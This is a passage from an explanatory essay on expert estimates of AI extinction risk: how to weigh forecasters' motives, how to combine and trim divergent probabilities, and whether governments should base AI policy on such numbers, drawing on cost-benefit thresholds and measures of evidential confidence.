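Companies may gain from either alarm or reassurance. Alarm makes a product sound powerful and may lead to rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Reassurance helps keep customers and avoid regulation. Safety organisations depend on donors who think the danger is serious. Some rewards aren't financial. A commenter on the institute's summary pointed out that if AI safety researchers are right, they are among the most important people in history, while a superforecaster would lose little by moving from 0.1% to 2% or 3%. But a forecaster known for resisting alarming stories might still find that move embarrassing.

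People's risk estimates are also hard to infer from their actions. *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk* infers from AI companies' rapid development of AI that they think the risk is much lower than safety researchers do. But a developer who thinks the risk is high may still continue if they expect rivals to build dangerous AI anyway, and Hubinger gave his "more than 10%" while working at Anthropic.

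Groups also influence what their members believe. For each side, the most informative question that would be resolved by 2030 was whether people on its own side would change their minds. The median concerned participant would drop to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Soares and Christiano, halved their estimates, but most sceptics wouldn't change theirs in response. The median sceptic would rise to 1% if the median superforecaster reached 5%. Rosenberg and colleagues think the likelier reason is that people treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, though some may just want to fit in. In either case, members' estimates are not independent.

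Bayes' rule shows how much a speaker's motive should affect the weight given to a warning. Suppose an observer gives a 10% chance that a new AI model is dangerous, and its maker then says it is. If the maker has nothing to gain, it might say so 60% of the time when the model is dangerous and 10% of the time when it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 6, and the observer's probability rises to 40%. If the maker profits from alarm, it might say so 80% of the time when the model is dangerous and 40% of the time when it isn't. The ratio is only 2, and the probability rises to 18%.

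If the maker would say the same thing whether or not it was true, the ratio is 1 and the observer should stay at 10%. A motive to exaggerate is no reason to go below 10%, because it doesn't make the statement more likely when the model is safe than when it is dangerous. The observer should give more weight to statements that require the speaker to give up something. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is good evidence that he was sincere about the danger, but much weaker evidence that he was right.

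Forecasts of AI progress show why a forecaster's motive to exaggerate isn't enough reason to reject the forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports that the median expert expected much less progress than the heads of leading AI companies, who have an obvious reason to promise a lot. But Todd found that the leaders exaggerated only slightly and that the experts expected too little progress.

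### The spread within each group

Probabilities can differ by a larger factor within a group than between the groups' medians. At the start of the collaboration, the sceptics' highest probability was 30 million times their lowest, while the concerned group's median was 250 times the sceptics' median. Among the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, the highest probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one.

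Seven of the superforecasters and experts in the tournament answered exactly zero. Without those seven answers and the top and bottom 5% of the rest, the estimates still ranged from about one in a million to 37%, so a few eccentric answers don't explain all of the disagreement.

Ratios can also make a disagreement look more meaningful than it is. One in a million and one in 100 billion differ by a factor of 100,000, but nobody has good enough evidence about AI to tell them apart. Estimates of 1% and 37% differ by a factor of only 37, but that difference matters far more for decisions.

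Each expert is also unsure of their own forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which covers 339 experts, reports that disagreement between experts and uncertainty within each expert's forecasts each account for about half of the total variance. A list with only one number from each expert leaves out the uncertainty within their forecasts.

### Three ways to combine five numbers

Suppose that five experts put the probability of extinction at 99%, 25%, 10%, 1% and 0.01%. Their mean is 27% and their median is 10%. Another method is to take the geometric mean of the odds, by multiplying the five odds together and taking the fifth root:

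(99 × 1/3 × 1/9 × 1/99 × 1/9,999)^(1/5) ≈ 0.082

Odds of 0.082 to 1 are a probability of 0.082 / 1.082, or 7.6%.

The mean is the right rule if exactly one expert has a sound model of the world, the others add nothing, and each is equally likely to be the one with the sound model. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the mean on these grounds and points out that the geometric rule can give probabilities that don't sum to 100%. Suppose exactly one of A, B and C will happen, and three experts each give 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric rule gives each event about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%, while the mean gives each a third.

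Using the median relies on the middle of the group being sensible, regardless of how far away the other estimates are. This protects the result from up to two absurd answers in a panel of five, but it also discards information, because the expert at 99% could switch to 11% without changing the result.

The geometric mean of odds averages the strength of each expert's case. It suits a panel whose members all have some relevant evidence and give more extreme numbers when their evidence is stronger. It also gives the same result whether updating on new evidence comes before or after combining the numbers. Suppose all five experts learn something that is ten times as likely if extinction is coming as if it isn't. Everyone's odds rise tenfold, and so do the combined odds. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities is 48% if the experts update before averaging, but 79% if the original average is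 updated instead.

The geometric rule has done slightly better in practice. On 847 settled questions from Metaculus, its average Brier score was 0.116, compared with 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the mean. But those forecasts ran only from 1% to 99%, so they don't show how the rule performs on a probability like one in ten million.

| Panel | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
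| 99%, 25%, 10%, 1%, 0.01% | 27% | 10% | 7.6% |
| The 0.01% becomes one in ten million | 27% | 10% | 2.0% |
| The 99% becomes 99.99999% | 27% | 10% | 45% |
| Without the highest and lowest | 12% | 10% | 6.7% |
| With two more experts at 1% | 20% | 1% | 4.3% |
| With two more experts at 25% | 26% | 25% | 11% |

Under the geometric rule, one person can move the result from 7.6% to 2% or 45% by adding a few digits to a number that was already extreme. A single answer of exactly zero would make the result zero, whatever the others said. That much influence would be reasonable if the extra digits represented extra evidence, but for AI extinction they probably don't, given how much people's tiny probabilities depend on how researchers ask for them.

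The mean is instead very sensitive to high answers. The expert at 99% contributes almost 20 of its 27 percentage points, while the expert at 0.01% has practically the same effect as one who says zero.

### When to leave out the extremes

Trimming, which means leaving out the highest and lowest answers, brings the three results much closer together, at 12%, 10% and 6.7%. Whether this improves the results depends on why those answers were extreme.

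Two examples in the comments on *Average probabilities, not log odds* use the same numbers but differ on whether to drop an outlier. In the first, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth person says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the tickets look like a bargain, so it is better to drop the tenth answer. In the second, ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus with a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine reason from the length of the sequence and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth looks up the sequence, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says 1 in 10. That answer should be kept because it is the only one based on knowing where the sequence occurs.

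An organiser should therefore remove an answer because it contains an error, such as a typo, a misread question or contradictory probabilities. When an answer is far from the others, the organiser has good reason to ask the expert to explain it, but should not assume a mistake from the distance alone. If nobody can check the explanations, it is reasonable to trim equally at both ends, provided that the organiser decides how much to trim before seeing the numbers. Otherwise, the organiser could too easily treat only the estimates they disagree with as outliers.

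Even fair trimming doesn't correct for who is on the panel. Adding two people who estimate 1% lowers the median from 10% to 1%, while adding two who estimate 25% raises it to 25%. Whoever chooses the panel can therefore change the median by a factor of 25, even if nobody changes their estimate.

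## Should governments act on probabilities like these?

Governments have to decide what to do about AI while experts still disagree. Restricting its development would be expensive, but allowing it would be disastrous if the pessimists are right. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base this decision on extinction probabilities at all.

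### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic: past cases, a theory, or the forecaster's own judgment. They think past cases can't help because extinction from AI has no reference class.

A theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases, as it does for human extinction by asteroid. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin farming worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI, where the main unknowns are how the technology will progress and how people will govern it.

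That leaves judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Recht similarly criticizes the "illusory objectivity" that charts and simulations give to forecasts of catastrophe.

A personal judgment is good enough for a horse race because anyone can ignore it, but people have to obey a law even if they reject the judgment behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that in a liberal democracy, the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. The government would be asking people who benefit from these models to give them up because of somebody's guess. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to extinction forecasts as academic research, or to companies using them privately.

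Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that politicians can interpret the numbers. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would use that label only for someone whose figure was about a thousand times lower. Both 1% and 0.01% sound small, but a 1% chance of billions of deaths could justify stopping AI development altogether.

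They recommend policies that would be useful "even if the risk is negligible", and reject restrictions on AI development because they expect such restrictions to increase the risk.

The duty to justify is the most important part of this argument. Without a reference class or a theory, the numbers are unreliable, but governments often have to act on unreliable numbers when they have nothing better.

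### Three replies

A government that refuses to state a probability still acts as if it had one. If it lets companies build superintelligence because it would give up too much by stopping them, it is treating the risk as below some threshold, even if no one has calculated that threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor do the same when they say restrictions are unnecessary.

A product manager at Metaculus made this reply in a post that disclosed the job and described the views as personal. The manager had also worked for the Forecasting Research Institute, and so had two professional reasons to defend forecasting. If restrictions would increase the risk, the manager asked, by how much? And if good policies should suit a range of estimates, what range?

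The post's best example is the invasion of Ukraine. In December 2021 the Metaculus community gave Russia a 34% chance of invading before 2023. The figure was 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two weeks before the invasion, when some commentators were still writing that it wouldn't happen. The forecasts were more useful than the commentary, though forecasters could watch Russian troops gathering and had many earlier wars for comparison.

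Another example in the post contains a mistake. It describes someone who puts the risk of extinction at one in a million and the chance of a huge AI-enabled cyberattack at 1%, and who would raise the extinction risk to one in a thousand if the attack happened. But a 1% chance of raising the estimate to one in a thousand means that today's estimate should be at least one in 100,000, ten times the stated figure. Readers can catch this mistake only because the post gives numbers, and couldn't have if the person had just called the risk "negligible" before the attack and "worrying" after it.

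Another reply is that uncertainty doesn't favour inaction. A commenter on the essay agreed that policies should help if the risk is negligible, but asked whether they shouldn't also help if it is high. Someone who can't tell whether the risk is 0.01% or 10%, and thinks the two equally likely, puts the overall risk at about 5%. The commenter also pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it.

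Narayanan and Kapoor say in a footnote that the burden of evidence falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom, and that they therefore don't need to give equal attention to reasons the estimates might be too low.

But the burden of proof could instead fall on developers, as it does on drug companies, which have to show that a medicine is safe before they sell it. A company that builds a system with some chance of killing everyone imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it and who could reasonably reject the company's guess that the system is safe. The principle that Narayanan and Kapoor use against restrictions therefore also counts against unrestricted development.

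When there is little evidence, whichever side has the burden of proof will lose. Placing it on developers to show that superintelligence is safe would therefore block the technology, while placing it on regulators to show danger would let it proceed, in both cases before anyone has assessed the risk. It seems fairer to ask for stronger evidence from each side as the harm it would impose on others rises, which means comparing those harms at least roughly.

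### The probability at which a precaution pays

Let p be the probability of extinction without a precaution, r the share of that risk the precaution removes, L the value of what extinction would destroy, and C the cost of the precaution. The expected benefit is p × r × L, so the precaution pays if

p > C / (r × L).

When American agencies assess safety rules, they value a life at about $10 million, a figure based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. The table uses that figure for L and counts everything per person. Its costs and effects are invented.

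| Precaution | Cost per person | Share of risk removed | Pays if p is above | At 0.01% | At 1% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections of new AI models | $50 | 1% | 0.05% | no | yes | yes |
| Safety research at 1% of GDP for ten years | $8,500 | 10% | 0.85% | no | yes | yes |
| A permanent ban on superintelligence | $2 million in lost benefits | 90% | 22% | no | no | yes |
| Shelters for everyone | $60,000 | 0.5% | never | no | no | no |

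Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% should both support the inspections, the research and the shelters, but only the second should support the ban. Someone who puts it at 0.01% should reject the ban, the inspections and the research. A government that accepts these estimates of costs and effects but rejects the research is acting as if the risk were below 0.85%.

The economist Jones (2025) made a more careful calculation of this kind in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* He assumed that spending could remove at most half the risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year if the risk of extinction over the next decade is 1%, 8.3% if it is 0.5%, and nothing if it is 0.1%. By his approximate formula, spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 0.33%.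 The rough estimate for the median LEAP expert, 0.2% by 2036, is below this threshold, while Hubinger's is at least 30 times the threshold.

The precaution's effectiveness matters as much as the probability. If spending were only a fifth as effective, Jones's break-even point would rise to about 1.7%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) concludes instead that society should pay at least 10% of its consumption every year even at LeCun's low estimates, partly because the payment in its model removes the risk completely.

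Support for the ban also depends on people's values. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) considered an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. Under logarithmic utility, a standard assumption about how much people value extra wealth, they should accept a risk of up to 33%. If extra wealth matters less to people who are already rich than this assumes, the limit drops to 2% or less. It can rise to 25% if AI also halves death rates. Two people who agree that the risk is 10% can therefore disagree about whether to build the AI.

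Narayanan and Kapoor fear that such calculations will turn into Pascal's wager, in which an enormous loss justifies any sacrifice, however unlikely the loss is. This can happen if L includes everyone who might ever live. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, agree that voters would not accept a policy that depends on counting all those people, and argue that governments don't need to count them. They consider a $400 billion package against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They assume it would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points over a decade. That would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, discounted at 7% a year for ten years, those lives are worth $646 billion.

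To break even, the package would need to cut the risk by only 0.062 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley put the total risk over the decade at about 1.85%, so the package would have to remove about 3% of it. If the total risk were really 0.1%, the package would have to remove 62% of it, which is much harder to believe.

Some of their precautions can be justified without an extinction forecast. Pandemics the size of COVID-19 have come about once a century, and COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Cutting the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is therefore worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic measures in the package cost. Narayanan and Kapoor could support these measures without accepting any estimate of p(doom).

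### Belief and Plausibility

A single probability doesn't show how much evidence it rests on. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests reporting two more numbers, belief and plausibility, from a branch of mathematics called evidence theory. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen. Plausibility is 100% minus the strength of the evidence that it won't.

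Lohn illustrates them with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and know nothing about the other three.

- The Belief that a star will come up is 1/6, because you know of only one star.
- The Plausibility is 4/6, because only two sides are known not to have one.
- The probability is 1/3, if you assume that the hidden sides are like the ones you have seen.

To apply this to AI, Lohn divides an expert's view into three parts that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). For the die, these are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and probability is C / (C + N), so very different views can produce the same probability.

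| [C, N, I] | Belief | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 25% | 99.7% |

The expert in the top row knows everything relevant and thinks the outcome is a matter of chance. The other expert knows almost nothing, but has three times as much evidence against catastrophe as for it.

The concerned group in the 2023 adversarial collaboration gave the 25% figure, while the sceptics gave 0.1%. Lohn shows that both groups could have had a Belief of only 0.05%. The sceptics' view could have been [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then have agreed about the evidence for catastrophe and disagreed only about the evidence against it. Nobody asked the groups for these values, so this is only a possibility, but it shows what a policymaker could learn by asking how strong the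 evidence is on each side.

A policymaker who has Belief and Plausibility as well as the probability still has to decide which to act on. The research programme is worth funding if the chance of disaster is above 0.85%. All three measures are above that threshold for the expert in the top row. The other expert's probability and Plausibility are far above it, but the Belief is below it. A policymaker who always acts on Belief will ignore new dangers until there is strong evidence for them, while one who always acts on Plausibility will pay to prevent any disaster that nobody has ruled out.

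The probability also depends on how the expert treats ignorance, which Lohn's formula leaves out. If the expert instead splits the ignorance equally between catastrophe and safety, the probability in the bottom row rises from 25% to 49.9%, and the chance of a star on the die rises from 33% to 42%.

Combining experts' views requires more choices. Lohn imagines two experts, one 15% certain of catastrophe and the other 20%. If both assign the rest to ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If both assign the rest to no catastrophe, it is 3% or 4.2%, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses. Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence, which few experts on AI extinction do. Lohn admits that his measures, like probability, are attempts to "quantify the unknowable", and that experts have had less practice with them. Their main benefit is that experts have to say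 how much they don't know.

### Confidence and the value of waiting

Intelligence analysts have faced the same problem for decades. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) distinguish the probability of a claim from confidence, which is how sound the analyst's basis for that probability is. They divide confidence into the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how much the estimate might change with further study.

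In 2007 American analysts were virtually certain that a reactor in Syria was part of a nuclear weapons programme. But they couldn't find the programme's other parts, so the head of the CIA told President Bush that he had low confidence in the judgment. Bush decided not to bomb the reactor. It was years away from producing material for a weapon, so he had time to wait for more evidence.

President Obama was much less sure that bin Laden was in the compound in Pakistan. The head of the CIA team said 95%, and the agency's deputy director said 60%. In the autumn of 2010, Obama asked for more evidence. By the spring the CIA had run out of ways to get it, and every week of delay gave the people inside more time to notice that someone was watching them. He ordered the raid. Obama acted at a lower probability than the one at which the other president held back, largely because of what each could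 learn by waiting.

Friedman and Zeckhauser tested these distinctions on 223 national security officials, who read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a terrorist threat. The officials were most willing to delay when analysts said their estimate could change with more work. When the estimate was unlikely to change, the officials were more willing to delay if the analysts disagreed with one another.

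Narayanan and Kapoor cite this research and note that AI extinction forecasts do badly on the reliability of the evidence and the range of opinion. These are good reasons for a government to be wary of imposing large burdens on people who disagree. But the possibility of learning more gives it little reason to wait for experts to agree if years of new evidence will barely bring them together. In the 2023 collaboration, even the best crux would have closed only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant. A government has more reason to wait if a particular test could soon show whether a precaution works, and less if waiting would let a company take an irreversible step.

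### What to ask instead

Harford doubts that the "ritual exchange" of p(doom) estimates is a good way to start a serious conversation about regulating AI. He gives the example of planners at a large mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast demand for computing power in the 1980s and 1990s. Even a perfect forecast would not have helped them, because they hadn't considered that customers might want that power in laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government could know the exact probability of extinction and still not know whether to inspect data centres, fund research or negotiate a treaty.

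Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose own estimate is among the highest, also wants people to stop quoting these numbers to each other. According to *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. The answers would be more useful to a government, because two people who both say 20% may disagree completely about policy if one thinks inspections would be enough and the other thinks only a worldwide ban would work.

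To choose a policy, a government needs to estimate the probability of catastrophe both with the policy and without it. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of an asteroid heading for Earth that engineers are sure they can divert. The probability of disaster is close to zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the mission for that reason. p(doom) has the same problem, because it already includes a guess about what governments will do.

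Forecasts conditional on a policy are harder to make and to check. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, November 2026) lists conditional forecasts first among the challenges for AI forecasters. If a government adopts a policy, nobody will find out what would have happened without it, so at least one of the two probabilities, with the policy and without it, will never be scored.
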